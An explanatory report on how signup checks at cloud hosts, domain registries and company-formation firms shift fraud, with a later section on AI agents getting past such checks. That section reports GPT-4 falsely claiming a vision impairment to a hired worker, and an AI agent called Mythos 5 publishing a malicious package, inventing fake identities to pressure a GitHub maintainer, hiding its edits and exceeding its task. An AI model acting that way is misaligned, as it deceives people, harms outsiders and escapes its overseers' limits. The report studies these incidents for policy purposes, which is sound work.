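Tighter signup checks should push some fraudsters toward stealing existing accounts, and even a small shift could offset the savings. Suppose a fraudulent new account costs a provider and its customers $100 on average, because its quota is low, while a stolen account with a large quota costs them $5,000. Preventing 1,000 fraudulent signups would save $100,000, but 20 additional takeovers would cost the same amount. A provider that counts only fraudulent signups could report a large success even though total losses hadn't changed.

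However, a rise in takeovers after a signup change doesn't prove that the change caused it. Microsoft says most ransomware attacks it sees now begin with stolen or compromised identities rather than break-ins to individual computers, so the trend may have nothing to do with stricter signup. A better test would compare takeovers at a provider that tightened its checks with those at similar providers that didn't.

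Takeover also has disadvantages for the attacker. The account has a real owner, who may see unfamiliar machines on the bill and complain. Login codes are harder to get past than signup codes because they go to the owner's phone rather than to a number the attacker has rented.

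## What happened when cloud hosts and domain registries tightened signup?

Stricter signup rules have driven fraudsters away from the services that adopted them, but the fraudsters have often moved to a competitor. When China began requiring paperwork for web addresses ending in .cn, spammers switched to Russian addresses within weeks and sent as much spam as before. Identity checks in Denmark removed nearly all suspected scam shops from .dk addresses, though nobody seems to have measured how many reopened elsewhere. The evidence from cloud hosts is more limited, but it shows that some fraudsters earn so little from each account that a small cost might deter them.

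### Mining cryptocurrency on free accounts

Some cryptocurrencies pay new coins to people whose computers perform the calculations that keep the currency running. On ordinary computers, this mining usually costs more in electricity than the coins are worth, so it makes sense only if somebody else provides the machines. Several online services give software developers a free monthly allowance to build and test programs on the services' machines. Security researchers call mining on these allowances "freejacking".

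*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a freejacking campaign that the security company Sysdig named PurpleUrchin. Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at the code-hosting service GitHub, 2,000 at the application host Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a smaller build service. In January 2023, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reported a total of more than 130,000, including 100,723 at Heroku. Some of the difference may be growth, but Unit 42 also had more than 250 gigabytes of data, and it describes its GitHub count as incomplete.

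Researchers attribute the campaign to a group based in South Africa and trace its activity back to August 2019. At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts per minute, or roughly 4,300 to 7,200 a day if it never paused.

The group's software dealt with CAPTCHAs, confirmation emails and limits on signups from one network address. Some providers also asked for a payment card. Unit 42 has high confidence that the group opened some accounts with false profiles and card details, used more computing than the free allowance and left the bill unpaid. One of the largest unpaid bills it found was $190, though it suspects others were much larger.

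Mining on these accounts was very wasteful. Morin estimates that each free GitHub account cost the company $15 a month, and that a miner would use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing to earn $137. These estimates imply that an account earned its owner about two cents a month, so a US phone verification at the recent average price of 26 cents would take 13 months to pay for itself.

Both estimates are rough. They value the computing at what GitHub charges customers, which probably overstates GitHub's own cost. The $137 also appears to assume the group was mining Monero, a better-known coin than the ones it chose. But even if the true earnings were five times as high, a phone code would have cost more than two months' income from the account.

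At Morin's rate, a miner would turn the $100 credit that some new AWS customers receive into about 13 cents. Ordinary cloud machines tend to be cheaper per hour than build services, so the miner would probably earn more than that, but still a small fraction of $100. A phone check that would make mining unprofitable might barely deter someone who wants to use the machine itself.

### Cards, quotas and the end of free plans

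Build services began cutting their free allowances well before Sysdig's report. LayerCI, which also runs a build service, reported in *Crypto miners are killing free CI* that GitLab announced restrictions in September 2020 and that Travis CI followed two months later, citing "significant abuse".

In May 2021 GitLab went further and required new free users to verify a payment card with a one-dollar authorisation before using its machines (GitLab, 2021). People who didn't want to give a card could still run their programs on their own machines and use many of GitLab's other features.

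The rule seems to have helped for a few months. GitLab's *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, a staff proposal from September 2021, says the rule reduced mining but that abuse was rising again. Staff believed some miners were using one card to validate many accounts, but this was partly a guess because GitLab had not kept the data needed to link accounts by card.

The proposal was to store each card's last four digits, its type and the time of validation. A member of the security team hoped this would let GitLab find and block every account connected to a bad card. But among a million cards, about 100 would share any given last four digits by chance, so GitLab would need the other details to avoid blocking innocent customers.

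It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the card rule. GitLab was also tightening usage quotas and stopping blocked users from running jobs. Mining had become more profitable as the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, according to LayerCI. Prices then fell sharply in the weeks around the card rule and had partly recovered by September, so abuse might have fallen and risen again in much the same way without any new check.

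Heroku removed its free plans, saying its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of them. It planned to start shutting them down on 28 November 2022. The cheapest machine would then cost $7 a month, far more than a miner could earn with it. Students and hobbyists lost their free hosting too, although Heroku promised a programme for students and nonprofits.

Heroku's announcement gives no figures showing the effect on fraud. PurpleUrchin rushed to open GitHub accounts in the same month that Heroku ended its free plans, so the group may have been replacing the free plans it was about to lose. But Sysdig had exposed the campaign in late October, so the group may equally have been trying to use GitHub before GitHub reacted.

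### From .cn to .ru

The evidence is better for domain registration, because outsiders can see which domains spammers advertise and when they were registered. A registry manages all the domains with a particular ending, such as .cn for China, and registrars sell them to the public. Spammers keep needing new domains because email filters soon block the old ones.

For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn address cost one yuan, or about 15 US cents, and required little documentation. On 11 December 2009 the Chinese registry announced new rules that took effect three days later. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the rules barred private individuals from registering .cn addresses. Everyone else had to submit a written application with a business licence and an identity card.

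Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the effect of the change in three collections of spam and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen spam addresses. New spam registrations under .cn nearly disappeared within days, while those under .ru, the Russian ending, rose to the earlier .cn level from mid-January. Spammers kept advertising .cn addresses for six weeks after the change, apparently from a stockpile, then replaced them with .ru addresses within a week, with no change in the total volume of spam.

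The lowest reported price of a .cn address also rose, to 69 yuan (about $10), and Liu and colleagues describe .ru as the next cheapest ending. Price could therefore explain the move at least as well as identity checks do. Much of the fall in .cn registrations also came before the announcement, perhaps because some spammers had inside knowledge. And .cn addresses were already becoming less useful to spammers because many networks outside China had started to block emails that linked to them, according to the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus (2009).

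Some spammers switched from registering domains to opening accounts with free web-hosting services. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* reports that links to these services became 25% more common in spam between 14 and 17 December. The registry's stricter check therefore moved some of the abuse to the hosting services' signup pages. Three days of data can't show whether the increase lasted.

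Russia planned a similar rule from 1 April 2010, according to KrebsOnSecurity. If spammers always move to the cheapest domain ending with the fewest checks, each country that tightens its rules makes other countries' endings more attractive. Liu and colleagues concluded that a higher minimum price worldwide would probably hinder spammers but that a local increase would do little.

### Identity checks in Denmark

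In November 2017, a study for DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk addresses, found 3,075 suspected scam shops, which made up 0.28% of all .dk addresses but 6.73% of active web shops. Most such shops sell counterfeit goods or collect card details.

The registry then introduced two checks, which DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) describes. Danish customers must identify themselves with the national electronic ID. Foreign customers receive a risk score based partly on what the registry learned from more than 2,000 earlier seizures of scam addresses. Those with no sign of risk get their address immediately, and low-risk customers have 30 days to document their identity. High-risk customers must document theirs before the address works.

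| Date | Suspected scam shops | Share of .dk web shops |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 3,075 | 6.73% |
| End of March 2018 | 475 | 1.03% |
| After further tightening | about 50 | 0.12% |

The first two rows come from DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*, and the last comes from its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*. *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* also reports that the registry had tightened the checks on foreigners again. Unlike China's registry, DIFO also applied its checks to existing customers, so scammers couldn't keep using addresses they had registered earlier.

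Very few customers seem to have sent forged documents. By June 2018 the registry had removed 3,816 addresses for lack of documentation, and DIFO mentions only four cases in which it rejected documents a customer had sent. Most customers never answered. The error rates of document checks therefore mattered little, at least for the scammers whom the registry caught. A fraudster with no easy alternative might have tried harder. Some who didn't answer may have been honest foreigners who missed the email or didn't want to send a passport, and DIFO doesn't estimate how many.

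Danish police were also asking courts to seize scam addresses, both before and after the change. But the number of shops had reached 3,075 despite the earlier seizures, so seizures are a poor explanation for an 85% fall in about four months. The registry, now called Punktum dk, links the decline to its public register of address holders as well as to the checks. Scammers who give their real names have more to fear if customers and police can look them up.

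Shops could have moved to other domain endings, but DIFO did not measure how many did. Verbraucherzentrale, the German consumer organisation, compared six European registration processes and found Denmark's the hardest to abuse, while Germany's registry did not check identity.

Newer Danish figures confirm that Danes can still reach illegal sites under other endings, but they don't show that the scammers of 2017 moved there. According to Punktum dk's report on 2025, Danish internet providers were blocking 3,578 addresses under court orders, of which 1,009 ended in .com and only seven in .dk. Danish authorities have less reason to ask providers to block a .dk address, because they can have it shut down at the registry. Nearly all the orders also concern intellectual property or gambling, which includes much besides scam shops.

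The Danish case is still the strongest evidence that an identity check can reduce abuse on the service that adopts it. The result also lasted. The registry had about 1.3 million addresses in 2025, and it found or suspected abuse on addresses belonging to 953 customers, some of whom may have been honest owners whose websites were hacked.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. If nobody knows who controls it, criminals can use it to hide their proceeds. International rules therefore require countries to make sure authorities can identify a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification.

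Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these firms do so. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants who each wanted a confidential company. Every email asked what identity documents the firm required. The researchers counted a reply as compliant only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

The firms' replies fell short of the rules in 48% of cases, and in 22% the firms required no identification at all. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in a separate American sample asked for certified documents. Several countries that license and regulate company-formation firms, including some tax havens, had near-perfect records, although some national results are based on as few as 25 emails. The researchers asked for offers without buying anything, so some firms might have requested a passport later.

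The researchers varied the emails at random. In one version, the customer came from a low-risk country such as Norway. In others, he worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, or for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which the researchers meant to suggest terrorist financing. In further versions, he offered to pay extra for confidentiality or mentioned that the US tax authority enforces disclosure rules. The table shows the results as shares of all emails sent.

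| Sample | Email | Required no ID | Required certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| International | Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| International | Terrorist-financing risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| International | Extra payment | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| United States | Low-risk customer | 11.1% | 0.4% | 72.6% |
| United States | Mention of tax authority | 7.6% | 0.4% | 79.9% |

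Firms should have asked riskier customers for more proof, but they asked them for certified documents less often. Findley and colleagues also conclude that a significant share of firms would break the rules for money. The table only partly supports this, because firms offered extra payment were less likely to ask for certified documents but no more likely to offer a company without asking for identification.

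Mentioning the tax authority reduced such offers in the United States, but mainly because fewer firms replied. Among firms that replied, the share requiring no ID fell only from 41% to 38%. The threat of enforcement seems to have made some firms avoid the customer rather than check his identity.

Most of the firms that never answered, though, were not reacting to risk. More than 90% of them also ignored a harmless question that the researchers sent later.

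Findley and colleagues also measure how easily an applicant can shop around. Their "Dodgy Shopping Count" is the average number of firms a customer must approach to get an offer without identification, calculated as one divided by the share of approaches that succeed. In the international sample that share was 8.4%, so the count was 12. Someone who emailed 25 such firms would have about an 89% chance of at least one offer, if the replies were independent. The count was 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries outside the havens, so a customer turned away in Jersey would, on average, have had better odds in rich countries such as Britain or the United States.

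Stricter laws have not obviously helped since then. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that 10% of approaches in a second round in 2020 and 2021 led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. They call the comparison tentative because the two rounds used different pools of firms. Many countries had introduced public registers of company owners in the meantime, but these often accept whatever people enter, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

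Among the countries with enough replies in the first round, those with stricter written laws did tend to have more compliant firms. However, differences in the law accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance.

Banks, which face much closer supervision, were hardly better at judging risk. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes thousands of emails asking banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, and larger sums made little difference. The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing each customer's risk.

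### What fraudsters lose by moving

Spammers could leave .cn so easily because their throwaway addresses were interchangeable. Moving is harder when an account has value that its owner can't take along. Liu and colleagues studied such a case at eNom, a large American registrar that cracked down on existing customers rather than adding a new signup check. The case still shows what happens to addresses their owners might want to keep.

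In September 2010 the domain registrar eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies, to find customers who were running illegal ones. Liu and colleagues had identified 1,223 .com addresses in pharmacy spam that belonged to eNom customers. By late January, eNom had suspended 825 of them (67%), and owners had moved 151 (12%) to another registrar. The researchers suspect that owners moved the addresses they had invested in, for instance by getting them to rank well in search engines, and let the others go. Owners had to move an address before eNom suspended it, because eNom did not allow transfers afterward.

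The 67% overstates what the agreement achieved, because 47% of the pharmacy addresses at other registrars also disappeared before they were due to expire. The comparable figure at eNom, which includes addresses that vanished without a recorded suspension, was 72%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the agreement accounts for about 25 of those 72 percentage points. eNom had registered only 9% of the pharmacy addresses in the spam, so even the full 825 amounted to less than 6% of the total.

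Scam shops in Denmark may have been somewhere between these cases. Danish shoppers might trust a .dk address more than a German or Russian one, so a shop that switched to another country's domain could lose customers. Some of the 3,000 shops may therefore have closed for good. Cryptocurrency miners have no similar reason to stay with one host, because coins mined at GitHub are worth the same as coins mined at Heroku.

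Miners, however, cost whichever host they move to money, so that host also has a reason to tighten its rules. GitLab, Travis CI and Heroku all restricted free computing without any law requiring them to. By contrast, a registrar that sells domains to spammers, or a firm that sells anonymous companies, collects its fee while others suffer the harm. It may even gain business when competitors adopt stricter checks.

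## Can AI agents pass signup checks without human help?

AI agents can open accounts by themselves at services that ask for little more than an email address and a CAPTCHA. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so on the real internet during tests of its hacking ability, although nobody had told it to open any accounts. It also tried to get a phone number but failed because it couldn't find a free one or the money to pay for one. Phone, card and identity checks are therefore still obstacles for an agent acting alone, but phone and card checks do little against an agent that can use the phone and card of whoever it works for.

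### What an agent has to obtain

An AI agent that can operate a web browser has all it needs for some signup steps, such as filling in a form, ticking a box or typing in a code. Other steps also require a resource, such as a phone number that can receive the code.

| Step | What the agent can do itself | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Form and terms of service | Enter details, real or invented | Nothing |
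| CAPTCHA | Solve many kinds, often after retries | A paid worker's answer, for kinds it can't solve |
| Code by email | Read and enter the code | An inbox, which may have signup checks of its own |
| Code by text | Read and enter the code | The use of a phone number |
| Payment card | Enter the details | A working card and sometimes the cardholder's approval |
| Identity document with a selfie | Upload the images | A real person's document and face, or convincing fakes |

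An agent with access to the inbox, phone and card of the person it works for already has most of the items in the last column. Without that access, it has to buy them, steal them or persuade somebody to help. The document check is the most demanding, though an agent with money could pay a stand-in to complete it.

A phone verification code usually costs less than five dollars, so the price will stop hardly any agents except those with no money.

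### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known test of an agent facing a signup check dates from 2023, and people did much of the work. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, was testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. In one run, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. After the episode drew more attention than the testers had expected, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explained what the model had done and what people had done.

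The prompt said that GPT-4 couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also included a working TaskRabbit login, a false name, a phone number, an email account and a debit card with a $250 balance. GPT-4 had no browsing tool, so a researcher clicked and typed for it and described each page to it in text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when GPT-4's commands were ambiguous.

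GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker. About 15 minutes into their chat, the worker reported that the account was open. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed giving it to a second copy of itself. The researcher deleted that proposal and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

GPT-4 then sent the worker a picture of the puzzle and got an answer, but a second puzzle appeared. The worker asked, apparently half-joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but it had expired by the time GPT-4 returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

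GPT-4 therefore never got into the account, and the only new signup was the worker's. The test did show that a 2023 model could write a plausible job advertisement and lie when a question threatened its task. It also showed how much the supplies mattered, since the $250 on the card would have paid for about 960 phone verifications at the recent average US price of 26 cents.

ARC Evals soon stopped giving this kind of help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), testers changed an agent's behaviour only when the model refused to continue, not when it was stuck. The group wanted to measure whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems, a combination it named autonomous replication and adaptation.

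*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how AI agents that copy themselves outside human control might emerge and cause harm. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, reports that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for this danger and concentrated on broader abilities, such as adaptation and general autonomy.

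Some of the most useful evidence on signup comes from hacking tests in which agents opened real accounts that the testers had not planned for. General autonomy scores don't measure how often an agent gets past a phone code or a card check.

### An email address, a phone number and no money

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the difficulties Mythos 5 had, besides its struggle with a CAPTCHA, in opening an account at PyPI, the Python software index. The model's task was to find hidden information on a simulated company network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the connection open. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it.

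Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. It found no free number service that worked, and its several attempts to get money for a number failed. It then went back to looking for an email address, found a free provider that let it sign up, opened the PyPI account and uploaded the package.

Phone checks worked in a narrow sense, because the agent never passed one. But they protected only the email providers that used them, and PyPI accepted an address from a provider that had let the agent in without one. Twitter had the same weakness when it relied on Hotmail addresses to confirm its users. If PyPI had required a phone code, Mythos 5 might not have been able to sign up, but this is a guess from a single run, and in another attempt the agent might have found a phone number or some money.

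The package ran on 15 real computers in the hour or so before PyPI's security system removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Making new accounts wait before publishing, or having a person review their first upload, could have prevented this even though the signup had succeeded.

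Mythos 5 seems to have believed that none of this was real. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. PyPI had no way to tell a mistaken agent's signup from a criminal's.

### Fake accounts on GitHub

A more serious case occurred between 25 and 28 July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer into approving the code.

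The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

In 2022, the PurpleUrchin miners were already opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute with programs that people had written for the purpose. At AISI, the agent worked out that extra identities would help with its task and created them, although nobody had asked for any accounts or written a signup program.

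Some agents in the AISI runs didn't need to sign up because they found and used accounts that an earlier agent had opened. The earlier agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. A stricter signup check would have applied only to the agent that opened the accounts, much as an identity check applies to a stand-in who opens an account and not to whoever uses it afterwards.

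The incidents show that agents can pass signup checks, but we can't calculate a false acceptance rate from them because neither organisation reports how many signups its agents attempted.

The evidence so far comes from very different settings:

| Case | Services | What people provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the worker | Real, with a researcher operating the browser | Logins, phone number, card, task and a hint | A worker opened the account, and GPT-4 never logged in |
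| Mythos 5 at PyPI | Real, although its instructions said it had no internet access | A hacking task | It opened an email account and a PyPI account |
| Mythos 5 at GitHub | Real, with internet access allowed | A hacking task | It opened several fake accounts, and other agents reused accounts left behind |

### From tests to ordinary use

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that agents went beyond their task in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) in AISI's exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs. These figures count every kind of unapproved action, so the share of runs in which an agent opened an account may be much lower.

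AISI's conditions also made such behaviour more likely than it would be in an office. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible to succeed without exceeding the agent's limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its own three incidents. That is plausible for malware and stolen credentials. But a filter designed to catch hacking might not block an agent from opening a hosting account to put its user's website online, because this is a normal task that looks the same whether or not the agent has permission.

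In August AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) also covers the company's everyday use of Claude, and none of its four categories of behaviour concerns opening accounts. The closest are submitting a sensitive form on a real website without good reason, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. An agent that does either might well complete a signup form to reach its goal. The nearest case from ordinary work is still that of Christian Posta, whose agent set up AWS services he had not requested, possibly using an account he already had.

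The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because they are hard to notice. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. AISI began its investigation after a security alarm about data leaving its systems. Anthropic and AISI could then read a record of what their agents had done and, in large part, why. A cloud provider has no such record, so if an agent signs up with its user's own phone and card, the account looks like any other customer's until the user objects to the bill.

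### Asking an agent whether it has permission

A provider could ask on its signup form whether the applicant is an AI agent and whether its principal has approved the account. How useful the answers are depends on whether agents tell the truth about their authority and act on what they know.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at AISI. When the record of an agent's work grows too long, its software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person and exceed its task.

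With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, though the researchers suspect this was partly because it recognised that it might be in an alignment test.

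In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, since Mythos 5 had false information about where it was. The AISI experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. If it were, an agent that knew it was on the real internet would rarely open accounts without permission, but in the experiments better information changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. The experiments are not conclusive, because all of them were simulations and the model may still have suspected this.

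If a provider put the question on its signup form, it would probably learn very little from the answers, except from agents that had no reason to lie. The models answered honestly when researchers asked them separately from the task, but an agent filling in a form is still working on its task. While working on their tasks, Mythos 5 had invented several people to deceive a maintainer, and GPT-4 had claimed to be visually impaired.

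The same experiments suggest that an order from the principal not to open accounts would help but might not always work. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such orders normally appear in the instructions at the start of a task, where agents may follow them more reliably than in a summary of earlier work.

### How Cloudflare opens an account for an agent

A provider can check a user's identity with a company that already knows the user, rather than rely on what the agent says. Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe, which began as an open beta on 30 April 2026, works this way. The user logs in to Stripe and gives the agent a job, such as building and publishing a website. The agent then requests a list of available services and picks the ones it needs.

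When the agent chooses a Cloudflare service, Stripe vouches for the identity of the logged-in user. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns a digital key that lets the agent start work immediately. If the address already has an account, Cloudflare asks the user to grant the agent access to it.

Stripe also sends a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the user without the agent seeing the card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month at each provider, so an agent that signed up with ten providers could spend up to $1,000 a month.

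This arrangement works well against an agent with no principal, because such an agent has no Stripe login. It is less certain to stop an agent that exceeds its user's instructions. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms of service, which gives the user a chance to notice an unwanted account, but Cloudflare doesn't explain how it verifies that a person, not the agent, accepted them. An agent that controls its user's computer might be able to use the Stripe login and accept the terms itself.

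Cloudflare also doesn't say what evidence of identity Stripe must hold. The user must link a payment method before the agent can buy anything, so for paid services the evidence is at least as good as a card, with a card's weaknesses. Cloudflare looks for existing accounts by email address, so someone with several Stripe logins might be able to get several Cloudflare accounts unless either company also compares the cards.

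Cloudflare says any platform with logged-in users can take Stripe's place, such as a company that makes a coding agent. If that company asked its own users only for an email address, its confirmation of a user's identity would prove little more than an email check does. Cloudflare invites interested platforms to contact it, so it may examine them before trusting them, but its announcement sets no minimum standard. As with AWS's newer signup route, the strength of the check depends on the easiest login that the provider accepts.

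The ways for an agent to get a cloud account with the provider's blessing differ mainly in who has been checked:

| Route | Who vouches for the customer | What a person has to do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare through Stripe | Stripe | Log in, accept the terms and add a payment method for paid services | $100 a month per provider by default |
| AWS's newer signup route | Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon | Have an existing login | Free plan until the customer upgrades |
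| Temporary Cloudflare account | Nobody | Nothing, unless they want to keep it | 60 minutes |

The temporary account's one-hour limit prevents some of the abuse that an identity check would otherwise need to stop, since an hour is too short to earn much from mining cryptocurrency. It is still long enough to cause other kinds of harm, as the malicious package on PyPI was online for about that long.

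Signed agent traffic is another possible form of evidence. The company that runs an agent attaches a digital signature to each request the agent sends, and the provider checks it. This would stop a fraudster's program from posing as a well-known company's agent, and it would let the provider complain to somebody when an agent misbehaved. But the signature identifies only the company, which may serve millions of honest users and a few thousand fraudulent ones. To tell them apart, the provider would still need a statement about the user, like the one Stripe gives Cloudflare.

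Even a perfect statement of that kind would not stop fraudulent principals. Someone with a stolen card and a Stripe login can ask an agent to open an account, and the agent will have that person's full permission. The rewards for fraud can also be larger than AWS's $100 credit. When Cloudflare announced the arrangement, it offered $100,000 in credits to new startups that incorporate through Stripe's company-formation service. For that amount, a fraudster could afford to register a company and pay someone to act as its nominal head.

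## What would a duty to refuse agent-opened accounts achieve?

A legal duty to refuse agent-opened accounts could slow a capable agent down, make large amounts of computing harder to rent, and give the provider a person to contact when something goes wrong, but it probably wouldn't stop the agent from getting one small account somewhere. Its effect would depend on what the law required providers to check. A ban on all signups by software would mainly turn away honest customers. If providers had to verify only large customers, the duty would burden far fewer people but miss an agent that needs a single machine.

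### The proposed US rule on identifying customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a business to establish who a customer is before serving them. Banks are already subject to such rules. *Executive Order 13984* (2021) told the US Commerce Department to propose one for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule would cover only foreign customers, but it would include free trials and accounts sold through resellers. The order's stated reason is that foreign attackers rent American machines and move to new ones before officials can obtain information about the old ones.

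The department had 180 days to propose rules but took three years. Its detailed proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would make providers collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and network addresses. They would then have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including, for a company, anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. Providers could choose their own methods, as long as these allowed "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would also have to state in their plans when they would refuse, monitor or close an account that they couldn't verify.

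The department accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version, without which the rule binds nobody. In January 2025 Trump revoked a later executive order on AI that was the basis for the proposal's requirements for foreign resellers and for reports on foreigners training large AI models. The services that providers launched in 2026 are consistent with no such duty being in force. For example, Cloudflare's temporary accounts let an agent put a program online without naming anybody.

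Even if the rule took effect, an applicant could avoid the identity check by claiming to be American, because providers would have to collect Americans' details but not verify them. A rented US phone number and a stolen American card would support the claim. The department seems to have seen the problem, since it asked commenters whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

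The rule also doesn't fit agents well. The order defines a person as an individual or an organisation, so an AI agent can't be the foreign person whose identity the provider verifies. If the agent acts for a person or organisation, the provider can verify them instead. If it doesn't, the provider could refuse the account because there is no one to verify, but the order doesn't specify what should happen.

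The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. It assumed that each company would have only 100 to 1,000 such accounts a year, which seems far too low for the largest cloud providers. At that rate, a provider with a million new foreign customers a year would pay $39 million, although it would surely automate most of the work.

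### What the November 2026 chip rule requires

A newer American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does require some providers to investigate their customers. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes checking who owns or controls those customers.

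*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can calculate. That is roughly the combined speed of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres can be counted together, so a company can't avoid the rule just by spreading the same work across them. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

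The threshold seems to apply to all customers from the listed countries combined, so an operator may need to know where even its smaller corporate customers have their headquarters. But the rule doesn't depend on whether a program filled in the signup form or a person approved the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using remote access to get around existing chip controls. An agent that rents one machine for an American or European user is outside that purpose.

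Two other measures have the same focus, and neither is about agents that open accounts. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets some advanced chips go to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses rigorous KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes as closing a loophole in the rental of AI chips.

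### Three possible duties

A law aimed at agents could ban signups by software, require a verified principal for each account, or require verification only when a customer's use or spending passes a threshold.

| Duty | What the provider must find out | Available evidence | Legitimate uses it would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on signups by software | Whether a person completed the form | CAPTCHAs, behaviour scoring, signed agent traffic | Authorised agents, company scripts, some assistive software |
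| Verified principal | Who answers for the account and whether they approved it | Identity documents, signed credentials, a statement from a company that knows the user | Anonymous use, customers who can't pass an identity check |
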